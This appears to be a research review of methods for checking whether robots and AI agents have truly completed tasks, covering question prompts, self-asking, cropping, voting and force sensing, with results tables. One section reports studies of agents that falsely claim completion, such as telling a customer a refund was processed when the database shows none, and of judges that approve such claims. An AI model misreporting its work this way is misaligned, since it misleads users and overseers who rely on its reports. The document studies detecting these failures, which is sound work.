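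Errors accumulate over a long task, as they do over a long list of questions. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared a planner that uses template questions, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", with models that choose actions directly from the picture. With coloured blocks in full view, the planner solved 46% of tasks and the direct models 9%. But in simulated homes, where the robot sees only part of the scene, the planner solved 5% and the direct models 34%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering gave no consistent benefit in either setting. The study measured planning success, not the accuracy of completion verdicts, but the state questions did check whether each action had worked.

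One remedy is to keep the probability of each answer instead of reducing it to yes or no. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) gives the example of a robot that puts away milk. The model might assign a 60% probability to the top shelf being clear and 95% to the bottom one. Reduced to yes or no, both shelves look equally safe, and the robot may knock over a jar that it couldn't see. Azran and Keren's method keeps the smallest set of possible scenes whose combined probability passes a chosen threshold, and the robot plans for all of them. They report safer and more successful plans. A success detector could similarly accept an attempt only if the required state holds in every scene in that set.

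This works only if the probabilities are trustworthy. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) warns against expecting that when a question concerns an object that isn't in the picture. In one such case, from Goko and colleagues, the apple and bowl were missing and every model judged the task a success.

Another remedy is to ask the same question in several wordings. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) asks the model each state question in five wordings and takes the majority answer. If the five answers mostly agree, it then asks whether the current view is good enough to trust the result, and moves to a new viewpoint if not. The second step seems more promising than the first, because only a new viewpoint adds evidence. But it works only if the model correctly judges its view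 to be inadequate, and a misreading could lead it to accept a bad view.

### Single cases of a corrected answer

It is hard to find published examples where a model classifies a task as successful from the final image, then reverses that classification when asked about an object. Such an example would be a clear demonstration of re-questioning.

The closest robot case is from DKPROMPT's demonstration on a real arm. The robot tried to pick up a toy eggplant and failed. The model answered yes when asked whether the toy was on the table and no when asked whether it was in the robot's hand, so the robot tried again and succeeded. However, the model hadn't previously called the failed attempt a success, so these answers didn't correct a false judgement. Earlier in the same demonstration, the model's answer to a question showed that a container was no longer in the gripper. This looks more like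 a reversal, but the robot had picked the container up and then dropped it.

In the LLaVA caption error from the previous section, the model mentioned something absent and then denied that it was there. This is an error followed by a correction, but it involves no task. *Can GPT-4V(ision) Serve Medical Applications?* (2023) reports that GPT-4V mistook a pelvis scan for a knee scan and reached the right diagnosis after further exchanges. But the user had corrected it, which is very different from asking a neutral question and letting the model look again.

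A second look can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In an example from *GuessBench* (2025), GPT-4o first guessed correctly what an image depicted. It then retrieved other images for comparison, changed its answer, and settled on a wrong one after three rounds.

These are all anecdotes, and researchers choose such examples to illustrate a point. None comes with a count of how many wrong answers the follow-up corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

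### Checklists and sceptical prompts for text records

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes a larger test of prompt wording, using judges that read text. It studied agents that wrongly claim to have finished, for instance by telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it. Five language models judged records of customer-service conversations. One prompt only asked whether the agent had completed the task. Another first told the judge to check five points, including whether the tool results indicated success and whether the actions matched the request.

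Each score below is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim of success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.50.

| Judge | Plain question | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.538 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.494 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.522 |

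The checklist made little difference on average. Hiding the agent's closing message helped Sonnet more, raising its score to 0.640, the highest for any judge and prompt. Advani also tried a sceptical wording, which warned that agents sometimes claim completion without doing the work. The paper gives no separate scores for this wording, but says no wording raised any judge's score above 0.65.

Advani ran a second test on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where the judges saw only the agents' calls to the software. The checklist for this test included a reminder that an agent that only reads data can't complete a task that requires a change. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.394 to 0.537, while Sonnet's fell from 0.368 to 0.274 and Llama's from 0.505 to 0.384. These scores are hard to interpret because every attempt had failed. They measure whether a judge rates false claims of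 success as worse failures than honest admissions of failure. A judge that correctly and confidently rejected every attempt would score 0.50.

The customer-service result is a reasonable warning not to expect much from a checklist, but it isn't a close test of state questions. The judges gave one overall verdict after reading the list instead of answering each point separately. They also saw only the agent's messages and the tool results, not the final state of the database. A question about a can in a bin directs the model to a picture of the bin. The equivalent for a refund would be to look it up in the database. Advani suggests that high-stakes uses will probably need direct checks of this kind.

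## Experiments in which the model writes its own questions

A fixed question catches only the failures its writer expected. A model that writes its own questions can handle instructions nobody has prepared questions for, but it can also go wrong in more ways. It can ask about something irrelevant, misread the picture, or draw the wrong conclusion from its own answers.

The idea of having a model write its own questions comes from work on text. Press and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 models questions that require two facts. To give the birth year of a book's author, for example, a model must know who wrote the book and when that person was born. The models often knew both facts but still got the combined question wrong, a failure that Press and colleagues called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found the same gap in newer models. Press and colleagues'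 remedy, self-ask, has the model write out the intermediate questions and answer them before it answers the main one.

Self-ask suits such questions because the model can already answer each part and only fails to combine the answers. With a picture, the model has to read each answer from the image, so any answer can be wrong, and the model then uses the wrong answer as evidence for its verdict. The choice of questions is also less obvious, because the birth-year question has one natural chain of steps, while "fold the cloth" could lead to questions about the cloth's edges or the person's hands.

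### One frame, up to ten questions

Storks and colleagues tested self-asking on first-person videos of everyday activities from Ego4D, a public collection. Each test case pairs an instruction, such as "Wash the lettuce", with a single frame. For the 1,000 successes, they took the frame from the moment when the action was complete. For the 1,000 mistakes, they took it from before the action, or from another video that showed a different action, a different object or both.

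Only 194 of the mistakes show the right scene before the action. The other 806 come from other videos, so a model can often reject them by noticing that the picture shows something else. The team didn't collect attempts that went wrong at the last moment, which are probably the hardest failures to catch.

Each question takes three steps. First, the model writes a yes-or-no question from the instruction and the dialogue so far. It isn't given the frame here, because early trials with the frame produced worse questions, including "Is is is is is?" The program blocks words such as "successfully" and "completed", which pushes the model to ask about physical states instead of repeating the original question.

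The same model then answers the question, seeing the frame but not the earlier dialogue. The program records answers below the 60% threshold as "Unsure". Storks and colleagues hid the dialogue because a run of similar questions and answers often moved the model from unsure to confidently wrong.

In the last step, the model sees the frame and the whole dialogue and estimates the probability that the person has completed the task. The program leaves this estimate out of the dialogue so that it can't influence later questions. Questioning ends after ten questions, or earlier if the probability changes by less than a set threshold for two rounds in a row or comes within a set distance of 0 or 1. For the most accurate version of LLaVA, the threshold and the distance were both 0.05. Dialogues averaged between two and seven questions, depending on the model and version.

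### Choosing better questions

The team tried two ways to improve the questions. One was to show the model questions that people had written for 20 other tasks, such as "Is the onion's skin removed?" for "Peel the onion". The other was to generate several candidate questions and score them by relevance and informativeness, the two measures from the tomato example. The program multiplied each candidate's relevance by the informativeness of its more informative answer and chose the highest score:

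|p(yes) − p(no)| × (1 − H(p)).

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the estimated probabilities of success after each answer, p is whichever is further from 50%, and H is the entropy in bits. The tomato question would score 0.68 × 0.86, or about 0.58.

The program's scores only partly match human judgement. People rated 50 questions for relevance and 50 answers for informativeness, and the rank correlation between their ratings and the scores was 0.55 for relevance and 0.33 for informativeness.

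### What the dialogues look like

In one test case, the instruction was "Drop the bottle of mustard on the countertop", and the person had done so. LLaVA asked about the bottle's location and correctly answered that it was on the countertop. That was good evidence of success, but LLaVA kept asking questions and later answered that the bottle was on the floor. With both answers in the dialogue, it judged the task unfinished. Hiding the dialogue from the answering step kept the model from noticing that its second answer contradicted its first.

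In another dialogue, the instruction was "Put the bottle in the cabinet", but the frame showed neither a bottle nor a cabinet. LLaVA answered that there was a bottle in the cabinet and judged the task complete.

The 60% threshold helped in a similar case. LLaVA asked in several ways whether a bolt remover was in a lawn tractor, although the frame showed neither object. The program recorded most answers as "Unsure", and LLaVA correctly judged the task unfinished. The threshold didn't help with the bottle, apparently because LLaVA was too confident in its wrong answer.

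Some questions were irrelevant. When LLaVA had to determine whether a person had tightened a screw, it generated a question about protective gear, then wrongly judged the task unfinished because the person wasn't wearing any.

### Whether asking beats not asking

The table compares self-asking with a single direct question about completion. "Better-chosen questions" combines the human-written examples with the scoring of candidates. Half the test cases are successes, so accuracy here equals balanced accuracy.

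| Model | One direct question | Self-asking | Self-asking, better-chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 55.4% | not tested |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 66.1% | 60.7% | 67.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 64.6% | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 62.2% | 63.5% | 66.6% |

In the experiments by Storks and colleagues, ordinary self-asking did worse than the direct question for three of the four models. The direct question is the baseline that matters to someone deciding whether to use self-asking at all, but they report it only in an appendix. They emphasise the gain from choosing better questions, which is 7 points for LLaVA.

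With better-chosen questions, LLaVA scored 1.7 points higher than with the direct question, a difference that could be chance on 2,000 frames. On the 500 frames that the team used for tuning, the two methods tied at 64.4%. InstructBLIP gained 4.4 points over the direct question and Llama 3.2 lost 2.9. There is some evidence that self-asking with good questions can help a weak model, but no sign that it helps models in general.

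The gain from better questions may also have little to do with relevance and come mostly from avoiding near-repeats. LLaVA scored 67.1% when the program instead chose the candidate question least similar to earlier ones and the model was still given the human-written examples.

GPT-4o performed best of the models when asked a direct question, but worst when it wrote its own questions. It wrote fewer than two on average, its confidence rose very high, and it did barely better than guessing. The reason is unclear. The form of GPT-4o's questions could not be controlled as tightly as that of the other models' questions, and GPT-4o was not tested with better-chosen ones.

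The tuned thresholds suggest that self-asking made GPT-4o more likely to accept an attempt. With the direct question, the most accurate threshold for reporting a mistake was a probability of about 98%. After self-asking, it was 19%. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o's probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1, so very different thresholds could give similar results. Storks and colleagues show the balance between false completions and missed successes only in a chart, and only for the open models.

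People didn't do much better than the models. On 100 of the frames, the majority verdict of three people was right 72.0% of the time, with a margin of error of about 9 points. GPT-4o's 69.2% with a direct question is well within that margin. Many of the frames probably don't show enough to answer the question, in which case dialogue about them couldn't help much.

Self-asking is also slow. LLaVA took about 11 seconds per frame with ordinary self-asking and about 61 seconds with better-chosen questions.

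### Relevant questions can be too hard

Storks and colleagues also trained LLaVA to write the kind of questions that their scoring program rated highly. Average relevance rose from a previous best of 75.5% to 95.0%, but accuracy was 64.2%, below the 66.1% that LLaVA achieved with one direct question.

Their explanation is that highly relevant questions are often hard to answer. For the instruction "Put some soil around the tomato seedling with the gardening trowel in your hand", the model asked "Is the soil placed around the seedling with the trowel in the person's hand?" To answer it, the model has to work out how the soil, seedling, trowel and hand relate to each other, which is about as hard as judging directly whether the task is complete.

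The team tested this explanation by favouring shorter questions. One version rose from 63.7% to 67.0%, using about four questions per frame with an average relevance of only 56.4%. This fits the idea that several easy questions work better than one decisive but difficult one. However, the evidence is weak, because the other three versions changed by no more than about a point in either direction.

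### Describing success before seeing the attempt

In the two-step method by Andrade and colleagues, the model also decides for itself what to check, but it writes a description of what the task should involve rather than questions. It bases this description only on the instruction and the opening screenshot, then judges the attempt with the description in view. For example, an agent asked to add the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart might take the first search result. Before seeing this attempt, the model can note that the agent should compare prices.

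The results below cover web and desktop tasks combined, for six of the 14 judges tested.

| Judge | Failure recall, one step | Failure recall, two steps | Success recall, one step | Success recall, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 70% | 93% | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 54% | 92% | 89% |
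| o1 | 62% | 73% | 80% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 25 points in failure detection and 14 points in accuracy. Both come from GPT-4.1 Mini and are the largest for any judge. Across all 14 judges, failure recall rose by about 15 points on average and accuracy by about 8.

Success recall fell slightly, by about 3 points on average. It fell for every judge except o1, so the paper's statement that the method "improves all metrics" is wrong. The gain in failure detection still outweighs this loss. Even for GPT-5, the strongest judge, failure detection rose 9 points and success recall fell only 1 point.

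Some of the lost successes are also debatable. If an agent must buy the cheapest product and buys the first search result, the benchmark's script may count the attempt as a success. The two-step judge tends to reject it because the agent never checked that the product was the cheapest. That rejection is an error only if the task requires the right outcome regardless of how the agent reached it.

The model's own description worked better than instructions written by people. Andrade and colleagues compared the two-step judge with an earlier judge that received evaluation criteria written for the web benchmark. The two-step judge had a failure recall of 71% and a success recall of 84%, compared with 53% and 83% for the earlier judge. Extended thinking alone caught 55% of failed web attempts. A description of the particular task seems to help more than general criteria or longer reasoning.

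Weaker models could write useful descriptions for stronger judges, and moderate errors in a description did little harm. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from setting a standard before the attempt can influence it. But a description can't help a model see what it has missed, and Andrade and colleagues trace many of the remaining errors to weak visual perception.

### Effects on the agents

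Better verdicts also made the agents more successful when they received the judge's feedback during the task.

| Task | No judge | One-step judge | Two-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| Desktop tasks | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Simulated robot hanging a tool | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The web result is the most convincing. The robot's improvement from 12 successes without a judge to 16 with one could easily be due to chance. The web agent used 2.2 times as many tokens with the two-step judge as it did alone, compared with 1.5 times as many with the one-step judge.

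Wrong rejections did little harm on the web tasks. The judge rejected successful work on 7.4% of tasks, but the agent usually checked its work and still succeeded. Only 0.8% of tasks turned from success to failure, while 10% improved. A strict judge would do more harm as a filter for training data, because the developer would lose every success it rejected.

In another experiment, the web agent attempted the same task several times and wrote notes after each attempt on what had gone wrong. When the benchmark's scripts supplied the verdicts, its success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds. With the two-step judge, it rose by up to 10.4 points. With the one-step judge, the success rate soon stopped improving, presumably because the agent had no reason to change an approach that the judge had approved.

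### Training through a guessing game

Self-asking can also produce training data. In *Vision-Language Model Dialog Games for Self-Improvement* (Konyushkova, Kaplanis and colleagues, 2025), two copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash play a guessing game. The Describer sees a target image and answers questions about it. The Guesser sees the target among other images and can ask up to three questions to identify it.

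In one game, the images showed a robot handling a dress. The Guesser asked whether the robot's arms were grasping the dress and whether the dress was fully unfolded. The Describer answered yes to both, and the Guesser picked the right image.

The team kept only the games that the Guesser won. To remove lucky guesses, they reran the final choice with the target in each possible position and required the right answer every time. They then fine-tuned the model on the questions, answers and guesses from those games. This gave them training data without any human labels of success or failure.

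The robot experiment used 200 recordings of a two-armed robot performing ten tasks. Each game used two frames from the same task. In the test, the model judged success from the final frame of a recording by answering a question such as "Is the drawer open?"

| Training | Accuracy on final frames |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| Task descriptions paired with images | 65.0% |
| Questions and answers without a game | 67.0% |
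| Game, Describer's answers only | 68.0% |
| Game, one round | 69.5% |
| Game, two rounds | 73.0% |

The second round used games played by the model from the first round. Together, the two rounds raised accuracy by 16.5 points, but other kinds of training on the same robot's images achieved much of that gain. The accuracies are all consistent with a test of 200 frames. If that was the size, one round of the game got only five more frames right than the questions without a game. The test frames may also have come from the same recordings as the training images, so it's unclear how well the gain would carry over to a new robot.

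The game seemed to produce more useful questions. Without it, the model mostly asked whether particular objects were present, as in "Is there a red ball in the image?" In the game, it asked questions such as "Is the cheese in the basket?" and "Is the robot's gripper holding the belt?" Two frames from the same task usually contain the same objects, so the Guesser has to ask what has changed. Comparing images from before and after an attempt might similarly help a model write good state questions.

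The trained model answered only one question per frame in the test, so this experiment doesn't show that re-questioning works. Konyushkova and colleagues also don't report how many of the model's errors were false completions. Training on the Describer's answers alone gave almost the same accuracy as training on one round of the full game, so practice in answering questions about the robot's images may have mattered more than practice in writing them.

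### Asking the model to reconsider

The simplest way to question a model's verdict is to ask it to check its answer, without new evidence or a more specific question. Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?*, on a task where the model names the object in a given region of a picture. After the first answer, they told the model to "Carefully review and refine your answer", and repeated the request twice.

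The comparison method was a yes-or-no check. In a separate request, the same model saw only the part of the picture that contained the object and judged whether the name it had proposed was right. If it answered no, it had to name the object again. The table shows the share of objects that each model named correctly in 100 crowded scenes.

| Model | First answer | After three requests to review | After three rounds of yes-or-no checks |
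|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 40.4% | 23.0% | 42.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9% | 28.5% | 39.3% |
| ViP-LLaVA | 35.9% | 25.7% | 36.4% |
| CogVLM | 16.0% | 9.1% | 18.1% |

On the first set of pictures, reviewing lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-4V's accuracy fell so much that it must have changed at least 43% of its initially correct names to wrong ones. On a second set, reviewing lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points for three of the models and raised it by about 1 point for CogVLM.

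The models changed right answers almost as often as wrong ones. Liao and colleagues report how well a changed answer after the first request indicated that the original was wrong. Their scores imply that LLaVA-1.5 changed about 23% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The figures are about 31% and 35% for ViP-LLaVA, and about 64% for both in CogVLM.

A verdict on whether a task is done might suffer less from this, because it has only two possible values. A model that changes a wrong verdict always corrects it, whereas it can easily replace a wrong name with another wrong name. But if a success detector changed its answers at LLaVA-1.5's rates, asking it to review its verdicts would lower its accuracy if more than about 57% of its first verdicts were right, which is true of most detectors worth using.

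The models could make good use of accurate feedback. When a perfect checker identified the wrong names for GPT-4V, its accuracy rose to 53.3% after three rounds, so the main difficulty was knowing which answers to change. The yes-or-no check helped with this, though much less than the perfect checker. Part of its advantage over a general review may come from the enlarged view of the object. But the three open models also distinguished right names from wrong ones better with the yes-or-no check than with a general review when they saw the whole picture with the object marked.

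### Whether newer models correct themselves

Studies from 2025 and 2026 also find little benefit from unaided self-correction, although the newer models don't always abandon their answers as easily. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) tried to prompt self-correction by adding words such as "Wait" to a model's output during training. At most 0.3% of the samples went from a wrong answer to a right one. Changes from right to wrong were also rare, because the model mostly kept its first answer. Rechecking of this kind would be unlikely to harm a success detector, but it would correct almost none of its errors.

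The appearance of reflection is also a poor sign that a model has corrected itself. *Sherlock* (2025) inserted an error into the first half of a model's reasoning and let it continue. Some continuations contained words such as "wait", "however" or "check", but these didn't necessarily reach the right answer. The appearance of double-checking is therefore not a good reason for a developer to trust a "done" verdict more.

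A model can also correct an answer without looking properly at the picture. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave models misleading reasoning to continue and found that their occasional corrections often relied on general knowledge. For instance, a model might reason that a kite is unlikely to be lower than a volleyball because kites are usually high in the sky. This works when the scene is typical, but it can mislead a model judging a failed attempt, where the expected result didn't happen.

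*ESC* (2026) describes a "self-correction blind spot", in which models can correct errors presented to them but struggle with errors in their own answers. One possible response is to start a new conversation, without the history of the attempt, and give the model its first verdict as a claim to check against the image. Agreement bias could undermine this, because a judge that tends to approve an agent's work may also approve a claim that the work is done. A question such as "Is the cup standing on the shelf without the gripper's support?" avoids presenting a claim.

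## Experiments that change the image instead of the question

A detector that wrongly answers "done" might answer the same question correctly if given a better picture, which would mean that part of its error came from the original picture. Researchers have tested this by cropping the picture and by adding frames, cameras or other sensors.

### Cropping to the decisive region

Navasardyan and colleagues tested cropping on FailBench in two steps. First, a model acting as localizer received the instruction and four frames from across the attempt, and drew one rectangle around the region it judged would show whether the attempt had worked. The localizer wasn't given the outcome, so the rectangle couldn't reveal it, though it could reflect the localizer's own judgement of the outcome. A program then cropped the footage from fixed cameras to the rectangle and left footage from wrist cameras and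 other moving cameras whole. Second, the detector judged the resulting footage with its usual prompt, settings and number of frames.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 63 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015), but about half of it comes from SimplerEnv, one of the two simulated collections. Without SimplerEnv, cropping corrected 165 verdicts and made 134 correct ones wrong, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

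The last column of the table shows what happened when Gemma-4-31B judged crops made with Gemini's rectangles. Changes are in percentage points.

| Collection | Gemini, full frame | Gemini, crop | Change for Gemini | Change for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 0.693 | 0.800 | +10.7 | 0.0 |
| RoboArena | 0.740 | 0.810 | +7.0 | −2.0 |
| Robometer | 0.850 | 0.900 | +5.0 | +7.5 |
| RH20T | 0.655 | 0.701 | +4.6 | +4.0 |
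| UR5-Fail | 0.828 | 0.857 | +2.9 | +0.7 |
| BotFails | 0.667 | 0.694 | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| REASSEMBLE | 0.567 | 0.591 | +2.3 | +2.6 |
| ArmnetBench | 0.723 | 0.743 | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| RoboReward | 0.840 | 0.860 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| RoboFAC | 0.933 | 0.950 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Robometer, simulated | 0.857 | 0.837 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| BridgeDataV2-Fail | 0.780 | 0.740 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| PhAIL | 0.918 | 0.873 | −4.5 | +7.7 |
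| REFLECT (failure recall) | 0.567 | 0.500 | −6.7 | +16.7 |

Navasardyan and colleagues say that cropping helped most where the workspace was wide and the decisive object small. Cropping gave Gemini its two largest gains, on SimplerEnv and RoboArena, but the same crops did not help Gemma on SimplerEnv and slightly lowered its score on RoboArena. Gemma had scored higher than Gemini on both collections before cropping. The objects are equally small for both models, so the benefit must also depend on how well each model handles a full frame.

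### Small details and missing context

The team also compared three ways of using the rectangle, again with Gemini drawing it and Gemma judging. Gemma scored 0.768 on full frames. Cropping to the rectangle raised the score to 0.787, blacking out everything outside it gave 0.784, and enlarging the crop to the size of the original frame gave 0.774.

Irrelevant surroundings that distract the model are a more likely explanation than small details. If small details were the main problem, enlarging should have helped most. Blacking out the surroundings worked almost as well as cropping, even though it leaves the object the same size. This evidence is modest, because the differences between the three methods are small enough to be due to chance. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo and colleagues let a model crop pictures for itself, which also helped little.

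None of these methods made assembly easy to judge. Their best result on REASSEMBLE was 0.652, with the surroundings blacked out. Removing distractions doesn't help much if the remaining pixels don't show whether the part is fully seated, or if the model can't tell from them.

Cropping can also remove evidence that the detector needs. In PhAIL, a robot arm tries to move items from one bin to another. The published scores and counts imply that Gemini accepted 11 of the 67 failures when given full frames and 17 when given crops, and that it accepted all 13 successes both times. Most of the failed attempts ran out of time, so a crop around one bin may have hidden items still waiting in the other, though the team didn't investigate this.

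On REFLECT, cropping likewise increased Gemini's false completions, from 13 to 15 out of 30, but the same crops reduced Gemma's from 11 to 6. The episodes are too few and the results too different to tell whether cropping generally makes false completions more or less common.

A badly drawn rectangle lowers the score more than a good one raises it. When Gemma drew the rectangles as well as judging the crops, its score fell from 0.842 to 0.727 on UR5-Fail and from 0.740 to 0.650 on BridgeDataV2-Fail. With Gemini's rectangles, its score didn't fall on either. These are the only two collections that provide just a start and an end image, so Gemma had little information for choosing the region. Also, in half of the BridgeDataV2-Fail failures, the robot handled the wrong object, so a tight crop around the right one could cut out the object that moved.

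### Why a vote of three models gained so little

A developer can also show the same image to several models and take a majority vote. In FailBench, the vote of the three strongest detectors barely beat the best one alone (0.78 against 0.76). A larger gain seemed possible, because the detectors often make different mistakes. On average across pairs of the 13 detectors, both misjudged only 28% of the attempts that at least one misjudged. The three strongest were all wrong on just 134 of the 2,197 attempts, so a method that picked a correct detector whenever at least one was right would be about 94% accurate.

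A majority vote has no way to pick out the correct model, so it fails whenever at least two of the three are wrong. If the third model was Qwen3-VL-8B, the published overlaps imply that exactly two were wrong on roughly 350 attempts. Adding the 134 attempts on which all three were wrong gives nearly 490 wrong verdicts, compared with about 530 for Gemma alone. In that case, the vote corrected around 190 of Gemma's errors but overruled around 155 of its correct verdicts. Even if the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored only about 0.82, because each model was wrong on a quarter to a third of the attempts.

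The vote may also have increased false completions. By the error-overlap method used earlier, Gemini accepted about 36% of failures, Gemma about 15%, and Qwen3-VL-8B about 40%. When Gemini and Qwen both wrongly accept an attempt, they outvote Gemma. If the models' errors were independent, the vote would accept about 21% of failures, more than Gemma does alone. The team didn't test requiring all three models to answer "done".

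### More frames and more cameras

Extra frames can add evidence that a crop or a vote can't. Chen's fine-tuned detector did much better on unfamiliar laboratories and robots with ten frames than with the final frame alone. All ten frames came from the main camera, so the gain probably came from showing the attempt unfold rather than from adding another viewpoint. A few frames may provide most of the benefit. Before fine-tuning, the model ranked a success above a failure 88% of the time with four frames and 90% with ten, though the prompt's wording also changed.

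A second camera doesn't always help. *I-FailSense* (2025) describes a fine-tuned failure detector that was 90% accurate on simulated recordings with one viewpoint and 88% accurate with two. In the failures it had to detect, the robot's behaviour didn't match the instruction, as when it carried out a different task. One camera can usually show that, which may be why this detector gained nothing from a second view, unlike the five that Liang and colleagues tested. A second view probably helps most when the first doesn't show the decisive evidence.

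### Counting objects when the container is hidden

A verifier can also deal with a hidden result by looking for evidence elsewhere in the scene, as *LADDER* (2026) describes. In its simulated benchmark tasks, a robot must place objects up to ten times, for example to sort fruit between a plate and a bin. The system splits the instruction into single placements, and a policy attempts each one. Gemini 3.7 Flash then checks each result before the system moves on.

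The system uses gripper readings to help decide when to question the model. It usually asks shortly after the gripper opens following a sustained close, or after a fixed time if that doesn't happen. The model receives only camera images, so the readings can't override the images in its judgement the way they did in the π0 policy that carried on without the cup.

The model counts the objects of the right kind at the destination instead of answering yes or no, and the program compares this count with the number that should be there. An object still in the gripper doesn't count. If the model can't see inside a container, its instructions are to account for every matching object in the rest of the scene. If it finds none resting elsewhere or in the gripper, it counts the missing object as inside. This works only if the camera can see everywhere else the object might be, because an object that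 has rolled off the table or behind a pot would also be counted as inside.

In one of the three task sets, RoboLab-Long, the model receives a wrist view as well as the main view. The prompt includes instructions to judge from whichever view shows the destination, and to rely on a close-up rather than a distant view in which the destination is small or hidden.

Over 23,145 checks, the simulator confirmed 88.6% of the verifier's "done" verdicts, so about one in nine was a false completion. The verifier recognised only 61.8% of completed placements. When it missed one, the robot kept working on it and sometimes ran out of time for later placements. Precision was lowest on RoboLab-Long, at 84.0%, even though that set had the extra view. The sets also differ in their robots and scenes, so this doesn't show that the view was useless.

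A separate test used 562 still frames from partly finished tasks. The table shows how well several recent models distinguished finished placements from unfinished ones.

| Model | Finished placements recognised | Unfinished placements recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.2% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.8% | 86.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.1% | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.6% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 59.4% | 96.6% |
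| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 54.0% | 97.8% |

These models mostly erred by missing successes, the opposite of the agreement bias in judges of software agents. But the test probably makes failures look easier to detect than they are. Many unfinished placements in a mid-task frame may be ones the robot hasn't started, which are much easier to reject than near-misses.

### Whether the gripper readings matter

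*LADDER* doesn't test the same verifier without gripper timing, so the closest controlled comparison is between robots with no verifier. Those that moved on when the gripper opened completed 21.7% of tasks, compared with about 18% for those that moved on after a fixed time. Adding the verifier to the gripper timing raised the completion rate to 25.0%.

VoLo, another system in the benchmark, asks a vision-language model about progress at fixed intervals and completed about as many tasks as the gripper-timed verifier. But on the largest task set, VoLo lost 17.5% of all placements because it wrongly judged them done and moved on, compared with 2.2% for the verifier. This fits Choe and colleagues' finding that frequent checks make a robot move on too early, but VoLo also uses different prompts and a different method of failure recovery.

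Depth measurements didn't solve the problem either. The PSP-Agent system checks its movements geometrically, mostly from depth images, for instance by testing whether an object has left its starting position. On average, it lost 16.2% of placements by wrongly treating them as complete, compared with 3.4% for the verifier that counts objects. PSP-Agent still completed more tasks overall (40.1%) because it was much better at moving the objects.

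### Force and touch

Force readings could help with the cases that are hardest to judge from camera images, such as a peg that looks fully inserted but isn't. In *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controls a robot arm using camera images, force and touch readings, and the arm's position. Written instructions guide the model to work out whether contact has occurred, is in the right place, and is going as expected. The model needs the images as well as the forces because a rise in force can mean either the intended contact or a collision.

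The team hid the force readings from the model, but not from the arm's low-level controller, in four simulated tasks: inserting a peg, wiping, writing and pivoting a box. Successful runs fell from 38 of 40 to 33 of 40, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.15).

The insertion runs give clearer evidence that the readings mattered. With force readings, seven of the eight successful insertions happened while the model was aligning the peg and correcting for unwanted forces. Without them, none of the seven successful insertions happened at that stage, and all relied on a forced final push that the instructions prescribed. The model evidently used the readings to guide the peg, but the experiment measured whether tasks succeeded, not whether the model judged them correctly.

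*Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation*, a 2025 paper, describes a way to check whether a robot arm has finished inserting a peg into a hole. The camera can't see the peg once it enters the hole, so a vision-language model compares the scene with a picture of the goal and combines the result with a check of the arm's final position. The position could show that the arm stopped too high even when the image looks right.

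Four of FailBench's collections include force or sound recordings, which Navasardyan and colleagues left out of their tests. Judging the same attempts with and without these recordings would show directly whether the recordings reduce false completion judgements.

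## Robots and software agents in operation

In a working system, the next step depends on the success detector's verdict, so one error can spoil later steps. Tests on recorded attempts can't measure this harm, because the verdict doesn't affect what happens next in the recording.

### Two choices made in 2024

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a system in which language models invent tasks for simulated robots and write the code that simulates each task. Its developers considered vision-language models too inaccurate to detect success, so the system checks for success with code.

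Checking completion with code avoids the risk of misreading an image, but the code can test the wrong condition. In one generated task, the robot has to sort bricks, metal scraps and planks into three bins and return to its starting point. The check counts a piece as placed once it has touched both the robot and the correct bin, so a brick pushed against the side of its bin counts as placed. The code also builds the bin as a solid block, so nothing can go inside it.

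*Robot Utility Models* (Etukuru, Naka and colleagues, 2024) used a vision-language model to judge whether a robot had completed its task, despite the model's errors. The paper trained policies for five household tasks: opening cabinet doors, opening drawers, standing fallen objects upright, and picking up tissues and paper bags. After each attempt, GPT-4o received every other frame from one of the robot's cameras, with a yes-or-no question written for that task. If it answered no, the robot returned to its home position and tried again, with a limit of ten tries.

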